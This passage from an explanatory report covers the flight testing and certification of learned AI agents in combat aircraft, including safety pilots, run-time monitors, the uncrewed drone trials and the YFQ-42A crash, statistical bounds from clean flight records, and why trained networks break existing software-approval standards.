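The model also treats the agent's failures and the pilot's as equally bad, which suits a question about winning fights. A safety pilot has to weigh unequal losses. If $p$ is the chance that leaving the agent in control causes a crash, $L$ the cost of the crash and $C$ the cost of a spoiled test point, the pilot should disconnect whenever

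$$pL > C$$

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as losing a test point, the pilot should disconnect the software whenever the risk of a crash is above one in 10,000. Most of those disconnections will prove unnecessary, so behaviour that would count as under-trust in SoarTech's model is often correct for a safety pilot. The rule is too simple when two aircraft are already close, because a sudden takeover can itself cause a collision.

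### Showing the pilot what the agent will do

SoarTech tried to improve calibration with extra symbols in a virtual-reality headset. One showed whether the agent was offensive, neutral or defensive. Another showed its estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. A third, accompanied by a tone, showed the direction and strength of the next hard manoeuvre.

Pilots found the first symbol useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. Taylor reported that the chance of winning was hard to calculate and was useful only if it was reliable. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display. The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the symbols down enough for people to follow.

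For a safety pilot, the manoeuvre warning may be the most valuable of the three. If the display shows a hard right turn and the aircraft turns left, the pilot knows at once that something is wrong. A warning before Have Remy's turn would at least have let the crew brace. But a neural network that maps the present situation to the next command does not contain a plan that engineers can read out. To predict a turn three seconds ahead, they have to run the network forward in a simulation of both aircraft and guess what the opponent will do. This makes the warning least reliable in a close fight, where the pilot needs it most.

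Taylor also pointed out that a system for calibrating trust must sometimes advise the pilot to trust the agent less. A company has little commercial reason to make its own agent's display give that advice, which is an argument for having someone else build the display.

### Steering the pilot's attention

Another approach is to influence where the pilot looks. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026) reports an experiment, partly funded by ACE, in live combat manoeuvres. Pilots did combat tasks other than flying, with and without a new "attention calibration system". The researchers recorded eye and head movements, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

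The abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size or the number of pilots, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. If the experiment was as small as the nine-pilot study, one or two unusual pilots could have shifted the averages substantially.

As in the earlier flights, the autonomy was not real. Smith and Schnell state that the agents "were simulated to be in control of the aircraft". This makes the rise in trust hard to interpret. The attention system did not improve the agents, so if the pilots' trust had been about right before, it was now too high. If they had trusted the agents too little, the change was an improvement. The lower workload is more clearly a benefit, because it leaves the pilot more capacity to deal with a fault.

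The abstract also does not mention whether pilots noticed faults sooner. Better performance on the combat tasks is useful in war, but it does not show that pilots monitored better, because a system could improve that performance simply by getting them to look outside less often. To test the system as a safety measure, the researchers would need to introduce faults and time the takeovers with the system on and off.

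### Does watching make pilots careless?

Long periods without an error may make pilots worse at catching the next one, an effect psychologists call complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do a simplified flying task while an automatic system looked for engine faults and occasionally missed one. The volunteers caught far fewer of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They did much better when watching the engines was their only job.

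A Georgia Tech study by Kolb, Jimenez Cortes and colleagues, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Non-pilots worked with an automatic pilot on a simulated maritime reconnaissance mission. They had to step in to keep the aircraft away from danger when using a basic autopilot, while a more capable one avoided the danger itself. Under a high workload, 70.3 per cent of participants passed a question about the situation with the basic autopilot, but only 44.4 per cent did with the more capable one. The researchers attributed this to lower engagement. A pilot who knows less about the situation will not necessarily miss a fault, but will be slower to judge what to do when taking over.

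Accidents show that professional crews can also miss automation failures. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 approached Amsterdam with a faulty altimeter that read as if the aircraft were already at ground level. The captain was instructing the first officer, and a safety pilot sat behind them. At nearly 2,000 feet, the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle. The aircraft was descending steeply, so low power at first looked normal. The crew did not notice the loss of speed until the stall warning sounded at about 460 feet, roughly a minute and a half after the throttle closed. Nine people died in the crash.

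ACE's flights had some protection against this. The safety pilot had one main job, and the crew set up a new run every few minutes, which left little time to get bored. Complacency is a bigger danger over a whole campaign. An observer who starts with no opinion and then sees $n$ runs without a fault can reasonably put the chance of a fault in the next run at $1/(n+2)$, which is about 4.5 per cent after 20 runs and 0.5 per cent after 200. Checking less often is partly a sensible response to such a record, but not once engineers have retrained the agent overnight, because the 200 good runs came from different software.

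The opposing view is that pilots learn how far to trust an agent only by watching it. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of their own flights and rated how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. The pilot takes over when the trust needed exceeds the trust felt.

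Pilots' trust in the software grew slowly during cruise, where the software consistently flew more smoothly and precisely than they did. The level of trust they required changed much faster, depending on the phase of flight. They held a hand over the disconnect switch during take-off and landing and moved it away in cruise. Pilots with well-calibrated trust should behave this way, because a fault near the ground leaves less time to recover.

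The same study also found that pilots sometimes disconnected the software for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when it taxied too slowly for their liking. Under ACE's measure of time per disconnection, that impatience would count as distrust. In flights with deliberately violent control movements, pilots accepted larger motions when they were flying themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control. The evidence is thin, since only five people took part, they rated their own trust afterwards, and several of the researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the software.

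The two positions can be reconciled. Experience is more likely to make a pilot's trust accurate if it includes failures, because a pilot who has seen only good runs has not learned how the agent fails or how long a takeover lasts.

Test teams can introduce the failures deliberately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulator experiment in which 13 fighter pilots watched four drones at a time for errors. Each pilot saw 24 drones over six scenarios, four of which included an unreliable drone. The experimenters knew which drones were faulty, so they could check the pilots' reports. The L-29 would suit a similar experiment in the air, because the safety pilot in front could stage a fault and stop it at any moment. Nine pilots with ten staged faults each would give 90 takeover times, enough to estimate roughly how long the slowest 5% of takeovers take. Pilots who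 expect staged faults will react faster than usual, so the team should scatter the faults among many normal runs.

### Supervising a student and supervising an agent

In a slide in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) proposed that ACE borrow from the way air forces train people, using "existing methods designed for humans" to mature autonomy and build trust. Instructor pilots are a natural choice as safety pilots because they have spent years watching students make mistakes.

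A safety pilot's job has a lot in common with a flight instructor's. An instructor lets a student's mistake develop, since a student who never sees the consequences learns little, but takes over while there is still room to recover. Similarly, a safety pilot who disconnects the software at the first odd movement loses the data the flight was meant to collect. Both have to know the last moment when they can safely take over, which comes earlier than beginners expect.

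An instructor can usually see a student's mistake coming. Students look in the wrong place, go quiet or grip the stick too hard, and most of their errors are ones the instructor once made. An agent gives no such signs unless engineers build a display for them. An instructor can also ask a student what they are trying to do and get an answer before the turn begins.

An instructor who has watched a student fly a difficult formation can assume that the student will manage an easier one. A safety pilot has less reason to assume this of a neural network, especially if its training concentrated on hard cases. A student also remains recognisably the same pilot from one day to the next, whereas the X-62A's crew can select a completely different agent between runs. The safety pilot's sense of what is normal may then be wrong.

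Agents are easier to supervise than students in one respect. When a student makes a strange turn, the instructor has to rely on the student's memory of why. When an agent does, engineers can give a copy of it the same recorded inputs on the ground and change them one at a time to find out which ones produced the turn.

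## Sub-scale drones and uncrewed jets

When no pilot is aboard to take over from an agent, software and people on the ground have to stop it. Test teams can reduce the risk of such flights by starting with small drones, which cost little to replace, or with piloted jets that stand in for uncrewed ones. ACE planned to use small drones but went straight to the X-62A. Other programmes have used both methods. Full-size uncrewed jets now fly beside crewed fighters.

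### The small-drone stage of ACE

In November 2020, DARPA hired five companies to develop ACE's agents, which were to progress from one-on-one dogfights to two-on-one and two-on-two. Small drones would have suited the larger fights, since a collision would have destroyed only drones. The live dogfights that DARPA later announced had one aircraft on each side.

Very little is public about the small aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL lists "live subscale aircraft" among its work for ACE, but names no type, flight or result. APL may have prepared some of these aircraft before DARPA dropped the subscale stage. There are no published small-drone results to compare with those from the X-62A.

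APL's safety software had already flown on small aircraft in 2018 and 2019, outside ACE. Thuloweit explains in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* that the software, Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), sits between the decision-making computer and the autopilot. It monitors the computer's commands and sends back the aircraft's position, speed and orientation. TACE intervenes if the aircraft breaks a preset limit, which makes it a form of run-time assurance.

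Air Force testers flew the TACE safety software for three days in February 2018 on the Lynx, a hand-launched drone, according to SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018). On 25 July 2019 they flew it on a jet about 12 feet long that could reach about 250 knots, Casem reports in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*. These flights tested TACE itself, and the software it monitored may not have been learned.

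### What a small drone can teach

Many faults, such as swapped signals, wrong units or old data reaching the agent, can occur as easily in a drone as in a fighter, and they are much cheaper to find in the drone. The interceptor in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* uses only off-the-shelf parts. Its neural network receives filtered camera data and moves the throttle and control surfaces, bypassing the autopilot. The researchers needed just three flights to estimate the aerodynamic constants for their simulator.

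Delay can also cause aiming errors in the interceptor. Its vision software takes time to find the target in an image, and the aircraft may turn in the meantime. The system then combines the old image with the aircraft's present attitude and gets the target's direction wrong. If the nose swings at 60 degrees a second and the image is a tenth of a second old, the error is six degrees. At 100 metres, that puts the target about ten metres from its true position, whereas the agent had to come within three metres of the target in training.

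The researchers also made the simulated camera lose its target more often at long range. At a distance of $d$ metres, the chance of detecting the target in an image was

$$P = 0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-d/150}$$

This gives 73 per cent at 50 metres, 40 per cent at 150 and 18 per cent at 300. The simulated misses came in clusters, as they do with real cameras. Flying against a real target lets engineers check such a model, and a failed interception does little harm. The figures apply only to that camera and vision software, so engineers would have to measure a fighter's sensors separately.

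Gusts disturb a small drone more than a fighter because the drone flies more slowly. An upward gust of 5 metres per second raises the angle of attack by about 14 degrees at a flying speed of 20 metres per second, which is enough to stall many wings, but by only 1.4 degrees at 200 metres per second. An agent that handles gusts well in a drone has passed a hard test, but has learned to respond to a much larger disturbance than a fighter would meet.

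### Why the results do not scale up directly

A small aircraft can fly the same shape of manoeuvre as a large one if its speed is in the right proportion to its size. Measured in aircraft lengths, the radius of a level turn is

$$\frac{r}{L} = \frac{V^2}{gL\sqrt{n^2-1}}$$

where $L$ is the aircraft's length, $V$ its speed and $n$ its load factor. At the same load factor, two aircraft fly turns of the same shape if $V^2/L$ is the same for both. The jet that carried TACE was about a quarter as long as an F-16, so its 250 knots corresponded to 500 knots in the fighter. The table compares a true quarter-scale model, with its weight distributed in the same proportions, with the full-size aircraft:

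| Quantity | Quarter-scale model | Full-size aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 knots | 500 knots |
| Radius of a 5 g turn | 340 metres | 1,380 metres |
| Time for the same manoeuvre | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Mass | 1 | 64 |
| Moment of inertia (resistance to rotation) | 1 | 1,024 |
| Stress in the structure at the same load factor | 1 | 4 |

Because the model manoeuvres twice as fast, a delay of a tenth of a second affects it as much as a fifth of a second would affect the full-size aircraft. An agent that copes with the delay in the model should therefore have some margin in the fighter. The structural results are less reassuring. The model's frame carries only a quarter of the stress, so abrupt manoeuvres that leave it undamaged could still overload a full-size wing.

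The air also behaves differently at higher speeds. At sea level, 250 knots is 38 per cent of the speed of sound and 500 knots is 76 per cent, at which air compresses enough to change the lift and the effect of the controls. Most small drones are also not true scale models, so an agent that moves the control surfaces itself will usually need retraining for the larger aircraft. An agent that chooses only heading, height and speed is more likely to transfer unchanged.

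### The XQ-58A flight of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory first flew its learned agents in an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, on a three-hour flight over the test ranges at Eglin. The agents came from AACO, the laboratory programme that had shared the X-62A with ACE in December 2022.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* lists the preparation as millions of hours of high-fidelity simulation, flights in the X-62A, hardware-in-the-loop tests with the XQ-58A and further ground tests. ACE had originally planned to fly uncrewed aircraft before piloted ones, but AACO did the opposite. This let a safety pilot catch serious errors before the team flew without one. The X-62A flights could not test everything, because the XQ-58A flies differently and connects the agent to the controls differently.

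Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" and that an agent had solved a tactically relevant "challenge problem". The laboratory's announcement doesn't describe the layers or the problem. "Challenge problem" is a general term, so the task may not have been a dogfight, although DARPA had called dogfighting ACE's challenge problem.

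The three-hour flight is weak evidence of reliability. Even if the agent flew the whole time without a failure, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate was no higher than about one an hour. The flight is better evidence that the laboratory could connect an agent to an uncrewed jet and recover the jet. To test the safety layers, testers would have to trigger each one on purpose, as the pilots did with Guardrails. The announcement does not mention such tests.

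Hamilton also said the agents would learn combat skills that were "immediately transferrable" to other programmes. Transfer is more plausible for the test methods and connecting software than for a trained network, because the network has learned how one type of aircraft responds.

### Piloted jets as stand-ins

The Federal Aviation Administration restricts uncrewed flights in US airspace, so companies often test drone software in jets with pilots aboard. Standard F-16s converted under VENOM serve the same purpose. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works has used the University of Iowa's L-29s, which ACE also used to measure pilots' trust.

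In flights announced in June 2024, AI gave one L-29 heading, speed and altitude commands during simulated fights against a virtual opponent. Each flight had eight test cases, including head-on fights, approaches from other angles and attempts to defeat a missile (Lockheed Martin, 2024). One aim was to test sim-to-real transfer, which suggests that the software was learned, though the company does not say so outright.

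By November 2024, the tests included a human "battle manager" in an L-39, who used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s. The L-29s worked together against two mock enemy jets with simulated sensors and weapons. The War Zone reports that the AI sent its commands directly to the L-29s' autopilots, an advance on ACE's early trust flights, in which a safety pilot moved the controls by hand. In a later demonstration, reported by the Operator Performance Laboratory (2026), two stand-in aircraft also flew a combat patrol and returned to base under autonomous control.

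Commanding a drone is harder for someone who is also flying an aircraft. Michael Atwood, a vice president at the drone maker General Atomics, tried using a tablet in the cockpit and said that "it was really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about the drone. The battle manager in the two-seat L-39 presumably left the flying to someone else, so the results may be better than a pilot in a single-seat fighter would achieve.

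Stand-in jets are a good way to test whether a person can give AI-controlled aircraft useful orders in real time. They are much less useful for learning how to operate without a safety pilot, because the pilot in the L-29 can fly home if the commander's radio link fails. A drone would need software to handle the lost link.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is testing two uncrewed jets in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, now called Vengeance, and the defence company Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. The main steps made public since October 2025 are these:

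| Date | Aircraft | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YFQ-44A | First flight test |
| April 2026 | YFQ-42A | Crash, followed by six weeks without flights |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | Missile fired at a digital target |
| September 2026 | Both | Flights beside crewed fighters reported |
| October 2026 | YFQ-44A | F-22 pilot directs the drone in flight |
| November 2026 | CCAs | Formation flight and long-range combat tactics reported |
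| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | Missile fired at a digital target |
| December 2026 | Both | Emerald Flag exercise planned |

In weapons tests, the YFQ-42A carried inert missiles before firing a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). It fired at a digital target in secluded airspace, so testers could check that the missile left the aircraft cleanly without relying on software to identify a real enemy. The article does not explain who or what decided to fire.

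The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. It awarded production contracts to both companies in June 2026, before either aircraft had fired a missile or, as far as is publicly known, flown beside a crewed fighter. Testing and production therefore overlap, and a fault found late may require changes to aircraft already built.

### Which functions are learned

No public account establishes that either aircraft flies a learned agent. When the YFQ-44A began flying, Anduril emphasised that it was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). That term describes how much a person has to do, not how engineers made the software. An aircraft can follow a route and land using only hand-written rules, and Have Raider's wingman flew in formation using conventional control theory.

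The November flights provide the strongest hint of learned software. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software enabled several CCAs to fly in formation and carry out combat tactics beyond visual range. Shield AI supplied learned agents for ACE, so it could have used one here, but Hivemind is broad enough to combine learned and conventional parts. Reports of the flights do not identify which part chose the manoeuvres.

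The autopilot is probably conventional. General Atomics attributes the YFQ-42A's crash to an error in calculating the aircraft's weight and balance, and does not mention machine learning. That calculation is a job for ordinary engineering software. Until the companies publish more, successful CCA flights are evidence about uncrewed aircraft and their supervision, but not about learned behaviour.

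### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the accident together. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for this aircraft. Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026).

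An autopilot needs the weight to choose a safe speed. The slowest speed at which the wings can hold an aircraft up is

$$V_s = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho S C_{L,\max}}}$$

where $W$ is the weight, $\rho$ the density of the air, $S$ the wing area and $C_{L,\max}$ the largest lift coefficient the wing can produce. Suppose an aircraft weighs 20 per cent more than its autopilot has calculated. The true stalling speed is then about 10 per cent higher than the calculated one, so an intended safety margin of 20 per cent shrinks to less than 10.

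The centre of gravity determines how strongly the aircraft responds to its controls. If it is further back than the autopilot is set up for, a given control movement raises the nose more than intended. The published cause does not include the size or direction of either error. Either error could be dangerous just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and has little height to recover.

A safety monitor placed above the autopilot, such as TACE, might not have prevented the crash. It can replace a dangerous command to the autopilot with a safe one, but the faulty autopilot would still have to carry out the safe command. The X-62A's original F-16 controls protect it against this kind of fault.

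Col. Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". That argument is reasonable for the aircraft itself. Losing a drone in testing costs money and delays the programme, but it may expose a fault that would otherwise appear in combat. However, people on the ground did not accept that risk, and an accident near an airport is more likely to hurt someone than one over a test range. A quick repair also does not show how many similar faults remain.

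### Supervising from another fighter

*Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported in mid-September that Anduril was still working towards demonstrating true teamwork with a crewed aircraft. A drone can fly beside a fighter without taking orders from it. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) describes similar flights by the FQ-42A as a step towards teaming trials.

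*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight in early October, acting as a "quarterback" who gave high-level directives. This commander's role is closer to that of the battle manager in the L-39 than to a safety pilot's. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to fly the fighter as well as direct the drone.

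At close range, the fighter pilot may have to dodge the drone instead of correcting it. If a drone flying level, 500 feet to one side, banks 60 degrees towards the fighter, it accelerates sideways at about 56 feet per second squared and reaches it in just over four seconds. If the pilot needs two to six seconds to react to a half-expected fault, finding the right button on a touchscreen would probably take too long. Automatic separation limits or a larger distance have to provide the main protection.

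Somebody on the ground can presumably also stop the drone, but published accounts of the F-22 flight focus on the pilot's orders. The Air Force has promised only "limited details" about Emerald Flag after the exercise. The most useful details for validation would be who was watching each drone, how often anyone intervened and what happened when a radio link failed.

### What takes the safety pilot's place

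Test teams can replace parts of the safety pilot's job with remote operators, automatic recovery, range boundaries and flight termination. A flight termination system is a separate set of equipment that lets a safety officer end a flight by radio, for example by stopping the engine and forcing the aircraft into a steep descent. The table compares the X-62A's protections with those that an uncrewed jet could have:

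| Fault | X-62A | Uncrewed jet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives a dangerous command | Safety trip or pilot disconnects it | Monitor replaces the command, or remote operator switches off the agent |
| Navigation data are wrong | Pilot looks outside | Operator compares the data with ground radar |
| Radio link fails | Pilot flies home | Software flies a planned route home or a holding pattern |
| Flight software fails | Pilot uses the original F-16 controls | Backup controls, if fitted, or flight termination |

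A remote operator can see the aircraft's recorded height, speed and load, but cannot feel an odd movement or look around from the cockpit. Faulty navigation data can cause errors in both the operator's display and the agent's decisions. Ground radar can provide an independent check on position, but it cannot show why the agent has started an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

Boundaries have to leave room for the aircraft to fall. If it is flying level at speed $V$ and height $H$, and the operator and radio link take a total time $t$ to stop it, a rough estimate of the distance it needs is

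$$d = Vt + V\sqrt{\frac{2H}{g}}$$

This calculation treats the aircraft after termination as a falling object without lift or air resistance. At 250 metres per second and a height of 6,000 metres, with six seconds to act, the aircraft would travel about 10 kilometres before hitting the ground. In a test area 40 kilometres square, a strip that wide along every edge would leave less than a quarter of the area for the test. The termination system must also destroy the lift. If it only stopped the engine, an aircraft that glides ten metres forward for each metre of height lost could travel 60 kilometres.

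An officer who terminates a flight too early loses the aircraft, a much greater loss than the test point a safety pilot gives up by disconnecting an agent too early. If the aircraft is over empty desert and the only danger is that it will crash, it makes sense to wait, because termination would make its loss certain. Near a boundary or another aircraft, waiting could get people killed.

Remote operators therefore need a milder option, such as switching off the agent and sending the aircraft to a holding pattern. Like the safety pilot's switch, this loses only a test point, so an operator can use it at the first sign of trouble. But it requires a working radio link and autopilot.

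## Flight hours, airworthiness rules and certification

In routine use, a learned agent would fly in many aircraft with no test team assigned to stop it. An air force could try to justify this with a long record of safe flying, formal approval under its airworthiness rules, or both.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance $p$ of failing on each flight, and one flight does not affect the next. The chance of $n$ flights in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record at a confidence level $C$, testers set this chance equal to $1-C$ and solve for $p$:

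$$p = 1-(1-C)^{1/n}$$

For ACE's 21 flights, the formula gives an upper limit of about 13 per cent on the chance of failure per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. When $n$ is large, it gives the $3/n$ rule used earlier for simulated fights. "Failure" here can only mean an event that is known not to have happened, such as a collision. The limit cannot be calculated for safety trips, because their number is not public.

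Even 13 per cent is too favourable, because the formula assumes one unchanged agent. If four developers' agents had shared the flights equally, each would have flown about five, and the limit for each would be 45 per cent. If every flight had carried a new version, the limit for each would be 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

To bring the limit down to one failure in 1,000 flights, a single version of the software would have to complete about 3,000 flights without a failure. At ACE's pace, this would take about 120 years.

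The best-known use of this reasoning is a 2016 estimate by RAND, a US research institute, that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was as safe as a human driver. That distance is 3 divided by a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

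Testers can do the same calculation for fighters, using flight hours instead of miles. Suppose piloted fighters have two serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. An agent would need to fly 150,000 hours without an accident to show that it was no worse. A squadron of 24 aircraft, each flying 250 hours a year, would take 25 years to do this. Hobbs and colleagues cite a far larger figure, possibly hundreds of billions of hours, for verifying an autonomous controller by traditional means. This seems high even by the standards of airliners, whose regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For that target, the same calculation gives three billion hours, which is also more than any test programme could fly.

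### One test aircraft against thousands of cars

In his 2022 briefing to the FAA, Javorsek argued that the Air Force had chosen a much harder path than the car makers. By his comparison, car makers would have spent 20 years moving from partial automation to full autonomy, with thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles. For air combat, the Air Force had set aside no years for this step and had one aircraft (the X-62A), two L-39s on the way and "very few" flight hours.

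Car makers could collect so many miles because a driver sat behind the wheel and corrected the system's mistakes. They sold or tested one assistance feature at a time. Waymo alone had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, and 36 companies were testing in California. Javorsek wanted the Air Force to turn its piloted aircraft into test aircraft in the same way, so that whole squadrons could collect thousands of flight hours.

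The Air Force already had features that could start this process, including Auto GCAS and Death Claw. Death Claw took over the last part of aiming the gun at a ground target, which is difficult for a busy pilot. The Test Pilot School flew it on VISTA in November 2017, and Javorsek reported much better aim and unanimously positive comments from pilots. The F-16s converted under VENOM are a small step towards his proposal.

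More aircraft would help less than the comparison with cars suggests. Five thousand hours without an accident would show only that the accident rate is no higher than 60 per 100,000 hours, which is 30 times the rate assumed above for piloted fighters. Flight hours are also less representative of real use. Self-driving cars are tested on the roads where people will use them, but a peacetime squadron spends much of its time cruising to and from the practice area and never meets an enemy trying to shoot it down. An agent could therefore fly thousands of hours and still have little experience of the situations that matter most.

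### Hours per disengagement

Because crashes are so rare, Javorsek proposed measuring progress in hours per disengagement. ACE had used this figure to study pilots' trust, but it can also measure the agent's performance. If pilots disconnect the agent $k$ times in $T$ hours, the average interval is $T/k$, with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Twenty-five disconnections therefore give the interval to within about 20 per cent. If pilots disconnect an agent every two hours, reaching that number would take 50 hours.

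To estimate how often the agent would crash without a pilot, engineers also need to know what fraction $f$ of the disconnections prevented a crash:

$$\text{crashes per hour} = f\,\frac{k}{T}$$

Let $f$ be the fraction of disconnections that would have ended in a crash if the pilot had not taken over. With one disconnection every 50 hours, an $f$ of one in 100 means a crash every 5,000 hours, and an $f$ of one in 10,000 means a crash every 500,000. Engineers cannot observe $f$ directly, because once the pilot intervenes they cannot see what the agent would have done next. They can estimate it by restarting each run in a simulator from the moment of disconnection and letting the agent continue, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

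A programme can also improve the number without improving the agent. Crews can choose gentler test points, and pilots who know their superiors are watching the figure may wait longer before they intervene. Javorsek, citing RAND's work, noted that miles are not enough to build trust unless the operator is engaged.

### How bounds and simulation reduce the hours

The reply to these enormous totals is that testers do not have to treat the aircraft as a sealed box. If a monitor can catch every dangerous command, a crash requires both a dangerous command and a failure of the monitor. With $r$ dangerous commands per hour and a probability $q$ that the monitor fails to correct one,

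$$\text{crashes per hour} = r\,q$$

If the agent gave one dangerous command every ten hours and the monitor missed one in 10,000 of these, the aircraft would crash about once every 100,000 hours (10 × 10,000).

 

Showing such a low crash rate by flying alone would take 300,000 hours without an accident. Testers can estimate $r$ in a few hundred hours because dangerous commands are common. They need about 30,000 interventions without a failure to show that $q$ is no higher than one in 10,000, but they can run most of these on the ground with the monitor's own software.

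Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the agent goes wrong. A faulty position reading can cause both failures at once, and then the true crash rate could be much closer to $r$. The method also covers only dangers that engineers can bound, which is why Javorsek's flow chart calculates risk from the bounds.

Simulation can reduce flight hours further if officials accept its results as evidence. Javorsek called for "flipping the current role" of simulators, presumably so that simulation supplies most of the evidence and flights check the simulator. His process starts with a statement of the simulator's purpose. Engineers then set the criteria it must meet, test it against them and submit the results to an official who decides whether to accredit it for that purpose.

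Officials must decide how much a simulated fight should count. If they treat a large body of simulated results as equal to $m$ flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ real flights without a failure is about $3/(m+n)$. Setting $m$ at 3,000 would lower the limit after ACE's 21 flights from 13 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but almost all of that improvement would come from the officials' choice of $m$. If the aircraft behaved very differently from the prediction in even one flight, they would have good reason to cut $m$ to almost nothing.

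### How flight software is normally approved

Aviation authorities don't usually rely on flight hours to approve software. They check how engineers made it. The main civil standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Engineers first determine what would happen if the software failed, and assign it a level from A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. At the higher levels they then work through a chain:

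1. They write requirements for what the software must do, such as "start a pull-up if the aircraft will pass below 5,000 feet within three seconds".
2. They divide each requirement into smaller ones, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from.
3. They write the code and record which requirement each part of it carries out.
4. They test every requirement and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised.

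At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. For a decision with three conditions, such as "below the floor, or descending fast, and not landing", this takes at least four tests, while testing every combination would take eight. If no test reaches a piece of code, either the engineers forgot a test or the software does something that nobody asked for.

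### Why trained weights break the chain

Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by trained constants $w_i$, called weights, adds them up with another constant $b$, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$y = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

A programmer can write a loop that does this for every neuron in only a few lines. One or two test inputs will usually run every line and produce both results of the only decision, so the tests reach full coverage in a fraction of a second. But engineers learn nothing from this coverage about how the agent fights, because its behaviour depends on the weights. They also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement such as avoiding a collision, although they can trace the loop to a requirement to "run the network".

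*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the engineering standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, gives the same two reasons for a new standard. People cannot directly understand the design of a trained model, and nobody can trace its machine-produced low-level design to the system's requirements. The two bodies had raised these concerns in 2021 in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, SAE International's analysis of why engineers could not reliably use existing standards for AI.

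Reinforcement learning widens the gap. A network that recognises runways learns from pictures labelled by people, and an inspector can check whether the labels are right and the pictures varied enough. A dogfighting agent produces its own training data by fighting, and no label gives the correct action at each moment. The reward and the simulator are the closest things to a specification, but examining them does not necessarily show an inspector what the agent learned.

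### The military airworthiness rules

The US armed forces approve their own aircraft. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFPD62-6* (2025), a policy directive of 11 April 2025, takes its definition of airworthiness from a Pentagon instruction. The department's *DAF Modernization Process Model v 15.5* (2025) dates that instruction to 3 December 2024. In essence, an aircraft in a particular configuration is airworthy if it can take off, fly and land safely within its approved limits. An airworthiness approval therefore does not cover whether an agent picks the right target.

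Engineers choose the criteria for each aircraft from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. The Pentagon's catalogue entry for the 2014 edition, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, describes the handbook as guidance that cannot be cited as a requirement. The chosen criteria become binding when the airworthiness authority approves them as the aircraft's certification basis.

In October 2022, six weeks before ACE's first flight, the U.S. Air Force's airworthiness office issued an advisory on learned software, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*. It warns that such software typically fails to meet all of the handbook's expectations for software verification. It says that programmes that want to use learned software for a safety-critical function may need a special architecture and their own set of criteria, and should talk to the office's experts early. The advisory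 allows learned software in principle but does not supply the criteria, so each programme has to negotiate its own.

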